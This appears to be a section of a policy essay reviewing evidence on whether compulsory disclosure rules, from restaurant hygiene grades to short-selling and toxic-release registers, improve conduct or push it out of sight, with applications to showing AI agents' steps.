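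The same arithmetic doesn't help much when an error affects only one person. If the agent wrongly assumes that the shopper has no pets, an expert looking at someone else's run won't find out. The aquarium's residency rule and the item missing from the pizza order were errors of this kind. The user has to catch these errors herself, and a short list of the agent's assumptions is more likely to help her than a log that experts appreciate.

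Even when a fault recurs, an expert has to recognize that it is recurring, which may require comparing several users' runs. The expert then has to report it, and the developer has to respond.

The argument about experts is therefore a good reason to let users open the full log, but a weaker reason to show it to everyone by default. Some experts, like the programmers who objected to "Read 3 files", would still be worse off if they had to open it each time, because with the log on screen they can notice a mistake they had no reason to suspect.

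## Has compulsory disclosure improved conduct in other markets?

Having to show an agent's steps might deter its developer from misconduct even if few users look. Governments have imposed similar disclosure rules on restaurants, mine owners and drug companies, and some of these rules seem to have improved conduct. But the best evidence for the most famous success has not held up, and in some experiments advisers behaved worse when they had to disclose a conflict of interest.

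*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviews what economists and psychologists have found about disclosure laws. All three favor disclosure, but they conclude that it often does little for the people who are supposed to read it. In one study they cite, fewer than 3% of consumers read websites' privacy policies. In another, 75% thought that if a site had a privacy policy, it protected their privacy. A survey of about 400 articles on product warning labels found no measurable effect on behavior or safety. Companies that have to disclose often change their behavior more than their customers do.

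### The telltale heart effect

Loewenstein and colleagues use the name "telltale heart effect" for cases in which a company improves its conduct because it must disclose that conduct, even though its customers largely ignore the information. The name comes from Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Tell-Tale Heart", in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floorboards.

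Most studies find that calorie labels change what people order only slightly or not at all. Yet when researchers compared fast-food menus from 2005 to 2011, they found that chains in places that required the labels had added healthier main dishes. The average main dish still didn't improve relative to chains elsewhere, probably because the heaviest dishes got heavier. Energy labels on appliances had a clearer effect on manufacturers. After the EU introduced the labels, manufacturers moved toward efficient models so quickly that A ratings became common for some appliances, and regulators had to add A+ and A++. The evidence that shoppers responded to energy labels is much weaker.

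Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that companies respond to disclosure rules even when customers aren't looking because the companies overestimate how many people are watching them, or feel guilty about what they have to reveal. They also wonder whether the effect would last once companies realized how few people read the labels. AI developers could realize this very quickly, because they can count how many users click "show steps". If only one in a hundred does, any fear that many users are watching should fade within weeks.

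Companies can also have good reason to worry even if few people read their disclosures. Some of those readers are customers. Before the United States required nutrition labels, the makers of fattier salad dressings chose not to label them, and sales of those dressings fell when labels became compulsory. Other readers act on behalf of customers or workers. A US rule on hazardous chemicals at work appears to have had more effect where a union could interpret the information. Raters can also use disclosures, and companies that received poor ratings for their toxic emissions later improved compared with companies that had better ratings or none. Journalists and investors can also put pressure on companies.

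A union or a ratings organization will still be reading a company's disclosures next year, so improvements that depend on such a reader should last longer than those that depend on the company imagining one. It therefore matters who read the disclosures in each of the cases below.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the scores at the door.

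Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Their results, published in 2003, made restaurant grading the standard example of successful disclosure:

- Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where displaying the grade was compulsory.
- Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by 0.7% for those with a B and fell by 1% for those with a C.
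- Hospital admissions for illnesses that usually come from food fell by 20%.

The higher scores are not reliable evidence of cleaner kitchens. Once the grades began, a suspiciously large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking a violation to help restaurants that would otherwise have scored 88 or 89. The hospital figures are more persuasive because lenient scoring can't reduce hospital admissions.

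Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that later researchers identified. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, an appeal to local policymakers, also links the Los Angeles grades to 13.1% fewer hospitalizations.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, initially took the result for granted. They were designing a trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, and planned to measure success by hospital admissions. Their calculations showed that admissions fluctuated too much for the trial to detect even a 20% fall. To understand why Los Angeles had been so different, they extended the Los Angeles hospital data from five years to 26.

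The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling by the time grading started. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to other southern Californian counties and found the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed their grading rules.

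The dispute turns on a comparison known as a triple difference:

effect of grades = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

The first bracket compares Los Angeles with places that had no new grades. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of anything that influenced digestive admissions in Los Angeles generally, such as a change in how hospitals admit patients.

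Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California, because the outbreak had hit both. Measured in logarithms, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 in both areas, a drop of about 17%. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the rest of the region. The differences (Los Angeles minus the rest of the region) are therefore 0.00 for food-related admissions and −0.01 for other digestive admissions, so the estimated effect is close to zero.

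Jin and Leslie left one term out of their equation, and so assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. With the same southern Californian comparison, their equation gives −0.28, which looks like a 24% fall caused by the grades.

The grades may still have prevented some illness. The corrected estimate for compulsory grading in 1995–1999 is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that designs with an acceptable rate of false alarms couldn't detect even substantial effects.

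Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. Food-related hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. Jin and Leslie suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have also improved restaurants in neighboring counties. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, because it also explains why admissions began to fall years before the grades were introduced.

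Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures. The remaining evidence suggests that diners used the grades and that restaurants had a financial reason to care about them, but it doesn't suggest that fewer people got sick. Grades for AI agents could have the same problem. An agent's grade might rise because its developer improved the agent or because an assessor was generous near the pass mark, and distinguishing the two would require a separate measure of harm to users.

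Restaurant hygiene scores also had more effect when they were harder to miss. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the city of San Francisco that added the city's scores to the review site Yelp. This reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Yelp then put an alert, based on the same scores, on the low scorers' pages. Purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, and the alert made a restaurant less likely to earn a second alert.

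### Mine safety records that were already public

A US law on mine safety is an even clearer case of making available information more prominent. Mine operators already had to report safety information to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which published it online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to repeat their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. They also had to file a separate notice whenever they received an "imminent danger order", which signals an especially serious breach.

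Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, puts the number of SEC-registered owners in the study at 151. The main results appear in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the business school where three of the four researchers worked:

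| Outcome | Change relative to mines outside the rule |
|---|---|
| Safety citations | About −11% |
| Injuries | −13% |
| Productivity | −0.9% |

Investors could already find nearly all of this information, but many may not have known about the agency's website or may have struggled to make sense of it. They already read companies' SEC filings. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an SEC filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The reaction was particularly strong among funds dedicated to socially responsible investing. Share prices also typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more after a safety citation when it appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the website.

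The 13% fall in reported injuries could reflect underreporting by companies that feared their investors, but two other findings suggest that safety improved. Citations fell by a similar proportion, and Woody notes that the researchers measured them per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections wouldn't explain the fall. Productivity also fell slightly, which safer working can cause but false paperwork shouldn't. However, companies with public investors differ from private ones in many ways, so the results could reflect some other pressure that affected only the former.

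The mine study is probably the best evidence here that disclosure can improve conduct. It also suggests that making information available somewhere may not be enough. Claude Code's full record of tool calls remained on users' computers after Anthropic shortened the display, much as the mine records remained on a government website. In both cases, people could get the information if they knew where to look, but its format affected what they did. However, the mine owners were responding to investors who could sell their shares. A programmer who sees file names on a screen can correct the agent but has far less influence over Anthropic.

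### Payments to doctors

Drug companies pay some doctors, for example to give talks, and critics worry that the money influences what those doctors prescribe. Washington, DC required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs. Loewenstein and colleagues report that marketing spending there, including gifts to doctors, trended downward from 2007 to 2010. This is weak evidence by itself that disclosure reduced spending, since companies might have cut marketing for other reasons, such as the recession.

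In 2009, the names and payments of the eight highest-paid physician speakers became public. Over the next year, their payments fell significantly compared with those of the next eight, who had not been named. Publicity is a plausible explanation, because doctors can turn down speaking fees and companies can stop offering them. But the comparison covers only 16 people. The top eight may also have had an unusually lucrative year, in which case their payments would probably have fallen more than the others' anyway.

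These figures also measure payments, not prescriptions. A doctor who stops taking a company's money may keep prescribing its drugs out of habit or because they are the best available. A fall in payments shows that disclosure has reduced a possible source of bias. To find out whether patients benefited, researchers would have to compare doctors' prescriptions before and after disclosure.

The same limitation applies to the American Medical Student Association's scorecard, which grades academic medical centers on their conflict-of-interest policies. Loewenstein and colleagues say the scorecard appears to have encouraged many centers to adopt stricter policies. However, a center could improve its grade by adopting a strict policy and enforcing it loosely. An AI company could likewise publish an excellent policy on commissions without changing its agent.

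### Advisers who have to admit a conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In experiments that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, advisers earned more, and the people they advised earned less, when the advisers' conflict was disclosed. The researchers attribute this to "moral licensing", in which an adviser who believes the client has been warned feels less responsible for giving honest advice.

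In a later survey, the same researchers asked people to imagine advising someone who would earn money for accurately guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. The adviser would get $50 if the guess was too high. People considered it less unethical to exaggerate the number if the other person knew about the $50.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, replicated the effect and then found a way to reverse it. In their experiments, an adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in. The client saw only nine of the dots, received the adviser's advice, and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within ten. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned $5 if the client guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. The researchers told half the advisers that their clients would learn about these payments.

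In the second experiment, which had 101 pairs, advisers could keep a conflict of interest and earn $10 if the client guessed at least 100 too high, or refuse it and earn $5 if the client was accurate. Again, some advisers knew their clients would learn how the advisers were paid.

| Outcome | No choice, conflict secret | No choice, conflict disclosed | Choice, payment secret | Choice, payment disclosed |
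|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers with a conflict | 100% | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration in the advice | 29 dots | 92 dots | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Clients within ten dots | 28% | 13% | 14% | 35% |
| Clients' average earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 | $0.71 | $1.73 |

When advisers had no choice, they exaggerated roughly three times as much with disclosure as without it. Clients' guesses were clearly worse on average, 100 dots too high with disclosure and 14 without it, though the differences in their earnings and in the share of accurate guesses could be due to chance. Clients who learned about the conflict said they trusted the advice less, but their average guess was slightly higher than the advice, so they don't seem to have corrected for the bias.

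When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, disclosure led many to refuse it, and the advice improved. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason. They earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who kept the conflict.

The two results are compatible because disclosure can affect both how many advisers have a conflict and how those advisers behave:

average exaggeration = (share with a conflict × their exaggeration) + (share without one × their exaggeration)

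Every adviser in the first experiment had a conflict of interest, so disclosure could only change how much they exaggerated. In the second, disclosure could also reduce the share of advisers with a conflict, which fell from 63% to 33%. That fall alone would have cut average exaggeration from 62 dots to about 32.

But having a smaller share of conflicted advisers wouldn't have reduced overall exaggeration if moral licensing had been as strong as before. Advisers who kept a secret conflict exaggerated by 99 dots on average. If disclosure had tripled that figure too, the average across all advisers would have risen to about 100 dots. Instead, those who kept a disclosed conflict exaggerated by 52 dots on average. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel entitled to exaggerate when a conflict is forced on them, but less so when they have chosen it. This is plausible but uncertain, because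 only 17 advisers kept a disclosed conflict, and the difference between 99 and 52 was not statistically significant.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could decide whether to disclose. When payment was secret, 39% accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. The gap between the last two figures is small enough to be due to chance. This is weak support for the argument that no rule is needed, because clients were told if their adviser had chosen not to disclose. Filmgoers get no such notice when a studio releases a film without showing it to critics first, and Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which these films initially did better than films that critics had seen and disliked. Voluntary disclosure of commissions by AI developers might work if agents from developers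 that didn't disclose carried the notice "this developer has not said who pays it", but requiring that notice would probably take a rule.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In other experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but sometimes followed it more, partly because refusing felt like calling the adviser corrupt. They resisted the pressure better if someone else told them about the conflict, if they chose in private or if they could change their minds later. Someone using an AI agent to shop for a vacuum already chooses in private, so she can ignore its advice without offending anyone.

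The participants in these experiments were individuals playing for a few dollars. An AI company might care less about feeling honest and more about the income, which could be millions, but unlike the anonymous advisers, it also has a reputation to lose. The experiments are therefore better evidence that it matters whether a conflict of interest can be avoided than of how many developers would give up their commissions.

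### When disclosure is likely to deter

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think governments should give up on compulsory disclosure. In a book that Bubb (2015) reviews in *TMI?*, they count 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage signing. They argue that most people don't want to make complicated decisions carefully, so giving them more to read won't help, and that simplifying the documents leaves out things that matter. Bubb finds this convincing for disclosures meant to help people deliberate. But he argues that other disclosures simply steer people's choices, and that lawmakers should test which ones work instead of assuming they all fail. The mine results also weaken the case against disclosure, because the rule seems to have worked through professional investors, without ordinary people having to study anything.

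The more successful cases share three conditions, which can be turned into questions about an agent.

| Condition | Question about the agent | Likely to pass | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct is avoidable | Could the developer stop it soon, at a cost it can bear? | An instruction to favor shops that pay commission | Mistakes that nobody yet knows how to train out |
| The information is verifiable and comparable | Would two auditors get the same figure from the same records, and could they calculate it for a rival's agent? | How often the agent opens each shop's page | The model's own explanation of its choice |
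| Someone with power reads it | Who will see the figure, and what can they do to the developer? | A company deciding whether to renew a large contract | A shopper who never opens the log |

Avoidability has the most direct experimental support. A restaurant can clean its kitchen and a doctor can decline a fee, but a developer may not be able to stop its model from misreading a page. A developer disclosing such a problem could be in a similar position to the advisers in the experiment who had no choice. If it labels every answer "AI can make mistakes", it might feel less responsible for fixing mistakes, although an experiment on individuals can't show that companies react this way.

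Disclosed information has to be easy to compare as well as accurate. Loewenstein and colleagues describe how *US News* once listed alphabetically the universities it ranked 26th to 50th, with each one's rank beside its name. Changes in rank had no measurable effect on those universities until the magazine began listing them in order of rank. If readers won't sort 25 names, few will compare two agents' raw logs unless someone first turns each log into a number.

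Disclosure also improves conduct only if the people who read it dislike that conduct. US rules require listed companies to publish what they pay their executives, partly to restrain that pay. Companies can avoid high pay, the figures are verifiable and easy to compare, and boards read them closely. Yet there is some evidence that the rules pushed pay up, because many boards wanted to pay their own executives more than the median. Similarly, a developer that learned its rivals were all taking commissions might decide to take them, unless customers or regulators objected.

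These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they need testing on agents before anyone relies on them. Suppose a rule made developers publish how often their agents favor shops that pay the developer, and how often cited pages fail to support the sentences beside them. If large customers read both figures, favoritism should fall sooner than citation errors, because a developer can delete an instruction to favor those shops in an afternoon but may need months to improve its citations. If favoritism hadn't fallen after a year, being able to avoid a conflict of interest would matter less than the dot experiments suggest. If it had fallen, auditors would still need to check that developers hadn't moved the preference somewhere the figure didn't cover.

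## When has disclosure pushed conduct out of sight?

Investors, company managers, factories and Instagram celebrities have all had the chance to move their conduct beyond the reach of a disclosure rule. Some cut back, and others may have found another way to continue. In one case, a disclosure rule seems to have increased hidden advertising.

### A simple model of stopping and hiding

Suppose an actor gains B from some conduct. The conduct costs c in its visible form and h in a hidden form, where h includes both the effort of hiding it and the risk of getting caught. A disclosure rule adds an expected penalty p to the visible form, such as the value of lost customers multiplied by the chance of losing them. The actor compares two amounts:

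gain from the visible form = B − c − p

gain from the hidden form = B − h

With B = 10 and c = 1, the visible form is worth 9 before the rule. If p = 12, it is worth −3 afterwards, and the actor's choice then depends on h.

| Cost of the hidden form (h) | Gain from the visible form | Gain from the hidden form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 6 | The conduct moves |
| 12 | −3 | −2 | The conduct stops |

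A harsher penalty doesn't help when hiding the conduct costs little. At h = 4, any penalty above 3 makes the hidden form the better choice, so raising the penalty from 12 to 100 changes nothing. The conduct stops only if hiding it costs more than 10, so a regulator has to make hiding harder, for example by inspecting companies or extending the rule to cover the hidden form.

Displacement can also be partial, because hiding is easier for some actors than for others. Suppose 100 companies misbehave openly, and their costs of hiding are spread evenly from 1 to 21. After the rule, the 45 with costs below 10 hide their misconduct and the other 55 stop. The published figures would show a 100% fall in misconduct, but the real fall would be 55%, which is still a substantial improvement.

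In a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage than by rewarding only the work it can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A disclosure penalty similarly rewards companies for looking good on whatever the rule measures. But a teacher's hours are limited, so more time on tests means less time on everything else, while a company that stops one kind of misconduct doesn't have to take up another. A disclosure rule with gaps may therefore still be better than no rule.

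### Short sellers who stop below 0.5%

Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. Under EU rules that took effect in November 2012, an investor whose net bet against a company reached 0.2% of its share capital had to tell the national regulator. At 0.5%, the investor also had to tell the public by the following afternoon. The public notice gave the investor's name, the company and the size of the bet. In October 2015, for example, anyone could read that the hedge fund company Marshall Wace had bet against 0.59% of Lufthansa's shares.

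Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2016), in *Flying Under the Radar*, obtained both the public and the confidential reports for German shares from November 2012 to March 2015. On an average day, 79% of open positions were too small to be made public. Small positions are normally more common than large ones, so that figure alone doesn't show that investors were avoiding disclosure. The researchers therefore separated positions at their record high from those that had once been larger. An investor whose position is at a record high of 0.45% has never had to publish it, while one who has come down to 0.45% from 0.6% already has, and so has less reason to stay below the disclosure threshold.

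The record positions bunched just below the threshold, and the others didn't:

- 17.0% of record positions were between 0.40% and 0.49%, compared with 8.6% of the others.
- Investors kept record positions in that range for 26 trading days on average. They kept them for 21 days in the range just below it and 17 days in the range just above.
- When investors next changed a record position in that range, they increased it 34% of the time, compared with 42% in the range below and 51% in the range above.

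Investors may have feared that publicity would lead lenders to recall the borrowed shares or charge more for them, which is one possible reason for stopping there. If so, they should have been especially reluctant to cross the disclosure threshold when shares were hard to borrow or trade, but Jank and colleagues found no sign of this. The decision depended much more on the investor. Those who had never published a short position were much less likely to cross the threshold, whichever share they were betting against.

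These secretive investors also seem to have had more to protect. The shares they bet against later did worse than those bet against by investors who sometimes disclosed. The published version, *Flying under the radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2021), concludes that the secretive investors wanted to stop competitors from working out their strategies.

Their fear of copying was reasonable. Lunde, Jensen and colleagues found in *Market Impact of Short Sale Position Disclosures* (2021) that a public disclosure made another one in the same share about 12 percentage points more likely over the next four days. Several investors might have reacted to the same bad news, so the researchers also looked at confidential positions in Denmark. Total short selling responded more than twice as strongly to changes in public positions as to changes in confidential ones. Other investors couldn't see the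 confidential positions, but short selling still responded somewhat to them, so shared news probably explains part of the effect. A trade association for hedge funds, which tend to dislike the rule, commissioned the study.

Short selling is legal and often useful, so there was no misconduct to reduce. Total short selling probably fell. Jank and colleagues cite research by Jones, Reed and Waller that found a decline after European countries introduced disclosure. The rule also counts bets placed through derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a share's price, so investors could keep their bets secret only by making them smaller.

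Other investors may have lost money because of that secrecy. When a secretive investor was just below the threshold, the share went on to lose about 1% a month more than standard models predicted. Jank and colleagues found no significant effect when they repeated the test at made-up thresholds. A likely explanation for the losses is that well-informed investors had stopped selling too early, so bad news took longer to reach the price and buyers paid too much in the meantime.

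### Company profits after Sarbanes-Oxley

Listed companies in the United States already had to publish their accounts when Enron and WorldCom collapsed in scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 made it riskier to publish misleading ones. Among other things, it required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the accounts and to return incentive pay after serious breaches of reporting rules. The Act is more than a disclosure rule, but it is still a test of whether disclosure pushes conduct out of sight, because it increased the risk of using one method to make profits look better.

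A manager can improve reported profits by adjusting the accounting, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Researchers call this accrual-based earnings management. In real earnings management, the manager changes how the business operates, by cutting research, offering discounts to bring sales forward or making more goods than the company can sell.

Making unwanted goods can raise reported profits because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. Suppose those costs are $1 million a year and the factory sells 10,000 vacuums. If it makes 10,000, each is assigned $100 of fixed costs, and the full $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 20,000, each is assigned $50, so only $500,000 counts against this year's profit. The other $500,000 is recorded as part of the value of the unsold vacuums, which makes this year's profit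 $500,000 higher. An auditor can challenge an optimistic estimate of unpaid bills more easily than a production plan.

In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) looked for both methods in the accounts of 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. For each industry and year, they estimated how far profits would normally differ from cash flow, given each company's sales growth and equipment. They treated any deviation from that estimate, in either direction, as a sign that managers had adjusted the accounts. They used similar estimates to find unusual production costs, cash flows and discretionary spending, such as research and advertising.

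| Unusual amounts, as a percentage of the previous year's assets | Scandal years, 2000–2001, relative to trend | After the Act, 2002–2005, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting adjustments | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Production costs | +0.8 (could be chance) | +3.2 |
| Discretionary spending | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| Cash flow | −0.7 | +0.7 |

The first three rows fit the idea that managers changed methods. After the Act, accounting adjustments shrank, while companies produced more than their sales seemed to justify and cut research and advertising. Cash flow rose, which is harder to explain because discounts and overproduction should both reduce it. Cohen and colleagues combined the last three rows into a single score for real earnings management. That score was already 0.033 above its trend in the scandal years, compared with 0.041 after the Act, so much of the increase came before the law.

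The researchers then looked at companies that had only just met a target, since those had the most obvious reason to manipulate profits. Among companies that narrowly avoided a loss, accounting adjustments that raised profits fell from 7.3% of assets before the Act to 5.2% afterwards. Their combined score for real earnings management rose, but it was lower than other companies' scores both before and after the Act, which is odd if these companies were the most likely to manipulate profits.

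In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of managers said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half would delay a new project, even if the company lost a little value by waiting. These answers make displacement plausible, though they don't show that managers used real methods more because of the Act.

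Cohen and colleagues are cautious about attributing the shift to the Act, because the scandals themselves made auditors, investors and managers more careful, and the researchers had no comparable group of companies that were not subject to the Act. A later study, *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, disputes that the shift happened. It found that both kinds of earnings management fell soon after the new regulations, and that real earnings management stayed lower while accounting adjustments eventually returned to their old level.

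Cohen and colleagues say their analysis can't show whether total earnings management fell, stayed level or rose. If managers did switch methods, shareholders might have been worse off even with a smaller total. An optimistic estimate usually reverses in a later year's accounts, but a company may never recover the benefits of research it canceled.

### Factories that drop off the register

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed an estimated 2,000 people. Two years later, the US Congress passed a law requiring factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The resulting public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, is a favorite example of successful disclosure. Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has called the program "tremendously successful".

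Factories report their releases to the register, but whether they must report depends on how much of a chemical they use. The threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical that a factory makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one that it uses in other ways. A factory that uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent for cleaning and releases 500 pounds of it can stop reporting if it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds. The 500 pounds then disappear from the register, although the factory may still release nearly that much.

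In *What do we really know* (2008), Bennear estimated how much of the apparent improvement in Massachusetts came from this gap. Massachusetts makes factories report how much of each chemical they use, as well as how much they release. If a factory stops reporting a chemical, the state asks why, but the factory doesn't have to answer. An earlier version of the research, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), explains the method in detail.

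In 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999, a factory reported a chemical one year and not the next. Factories gave a reason in about a third of these cases. Two-thirds of the reasons given were that the factory still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold. For the remaining cases, Bennear predicted whether the reason was the same, using factors such as how much of the chemical the factory had used and released.

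Nobody knows how much pollution these factories released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear tried three assumptions about the amount. The table gives the results for pollution released at the factory itself.

| Assumed releases after a factory fell below the threshold | Fall in releases, 1990–1999 |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Shrinking at the rate typical of factories that still reported | 68% |
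| The same amount every year | 43% |

Taking the register at face value means making the first assumption. Under the last assumption, factories that had stopped reporting accounted for up to about 40% of the apparent improvement. That estimate is probably too high, because a factory that uses less of a chemical will often release less of it. When Bennear counted only factories that had said they were below the threshold, the share dropped to between 15% and 17%. The true share could be higher than that, since most factories didn't answer.

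Even in the pessimistic case, releases at the factories fell by 43%, though this is less than the drop recorded in the register. Disclosure may not have caused all of that decline. In a survey from the early 1990s cited in EPA's volume, complying with other regulations was one of the two reasons factories gave most often for cutting their releases.

Factories closest to the 10,000-pound threshold were the most likely to drop below it, as you would expect if they were trying to avoid disclosure. But some may have had other reasons. A factory using 10,100 pounds could also fall below the threshold because it lost a customer. In either case, the public can no longer see the factory's remaining pollution.

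The gap was a bigger problem for comparisons between factories. Bennear divided them into four equal groups by their releases. Including the missing releases could move up to 45% of factories into a different group. Up to 66% of the factories that had looked cleanest would have ranked worse, or 33% if Bennear counted only the factories that gave their reason. A journalist could therefore use the register to report that pollution had fallen, but might easily be wrong about which factories were cleanest.

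### Influencers who advertise more

The best evidence here that hidden conduct can increase comes from German influencers, people with large social media followings whom companies pay to recommend products. In October 2016, Germany's state media authorities announced that existing rules on labeling advertisements also applied to social media. Courts soon began fining people who ignored the rules. One fitness influencer had to pay more than €10,000 in 2017 for failing to label a video.

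Ershov and Mitchell (2021) used Spain for comparison in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* because it had no similar campaign. They started with 12,000 Instagram influencers, half from Germany and half from Spain, and matched about 600 from Germany with 600 similar ones from Spain. As the restaurant researchers did with Los Angeles, they subtracted the change in the Spanish group from the change in the German group to remove shared trends, such as Instagram's growing popularity with advertisers.

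Ershov and Mitchell looked for hidden advertisements in two ways. They searched posts for telltale words, including discount offers and nearly 1,000 brand names. They also trained software on labeled advertisements to find unlabeled posts with similar language. By either method, advertising's share of German posts rose by between 3 and 7 percentage points after the rules tightened. German influencers used more labels, but they also posted more advertisements without them.

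In the published version, Ershov and Mitchell (2025) put the increase in sponsored content at 12%. They also found that hidden advertisements made up a larger share of what people saw. Posts received fewer likes and comments, which suggests followers didn't enjoy the change.

The increase in unlabeled advertising is more worrying than the increase in labeled advertising, because the rules were supposed to stop influencers from advertising without labels. Labeled advertising isn't misconduct, and it may have increased because influencers felt more comfortable advertising openly, or because followers minded advertisements less when they could recognize and skip them.

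Labels can make a hidden advertisement more valuable. Suppose an influencer publishes 100 posts and companies have paid for 30 of them. Without labels, a follower who knows this should give any post a 70% chance of being genuine. If the influencer labels 20 of the advertisements, 80 posts remain unlabeled, and 70 of those are genuine. An unlabeled post now has about an 88% chance of being genuine, so followers have more reason to trust the ten advertisements that were not labeled.

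In the model, this raises B for the hidden form. If B rises from 10 to 14, an influencer whose cost of hiding is 12 gains 2 by hiding an advertisement instead of stopping, as she would have before. Ershov and Mitchell found some support for this explanation. After the rules tightened, hidden advertisements in Germany gained likes relative to posts that weren't advertisements.

Labeling a post as an advertisement also seems to greatly reduce the likes it receives. During a few days in December 2018, the celebrity Kylie Jenner published an ordinary post that received more than 5 million likes and a labeled advertisement that received 1.8 million. A post thanking an interior decorator, with a link to the decorator's website, received 2.9 million. Ershov and Mitchell offer it as an example of a possible hidden advertisement, though there is no proof that the decorator paid for it. The posts also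 had different subjects, so the label can't explain the whole difference.

Hiding that a post is paid carries little financial risk if enforcement is rare. If one undisclosed advertisement in a thousand led to a €10,000 fine, the expected fine would be €10 per post. INFORMS's *New Study Finds that Over 95% of Sponsored Influencer Posts on Twitter* (2025) reports that influencers on Twitter left more than 95% of their paid posts unlabeled, and that many consumers couldn't recognize those posts as advertising.

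The German result depends on how well the researchers identified advertisements they couldn't observe directly. They assumed that nobody labels an unpaid post as an advertisement. But one German court ruled that influencers who had ever used an account commercially had to label every post on it. A higher court overturned this, but some influencers may have labeled unpaid posts as a precaution in the meantime, and software trained on those labels could have mistaken other unpaid posts for advertising. The search for telltale words doesn't have this problem, and it also found an increase. It would have missed products advertised only in pictures, because the researchers didn't collect images.

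Influencer advertising might also have grown faster in Germany than in Spain for reasons unrelated to the rules. Ershov and Mitchell found no sign that the two countries had been diverging beforehand, which makes this less likely. Hidden advertising probably rose, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

### When conduct is likely to move

A sharp threshold gives people a large reward for a small change. An investor whose short position grows from 0.49% to 0.50% of a company's shares has to disclose the whole position, and a factory just above a reporting threshold can stop reporting its releases of a chemical by using 2% less of it. Lowering the threshold reveals more conduct, but people just above the new line have the same reason to get below it. The EU's short-selling rule handles this better, because investors below the public threshold still have to report their positions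 privately to the regulator.

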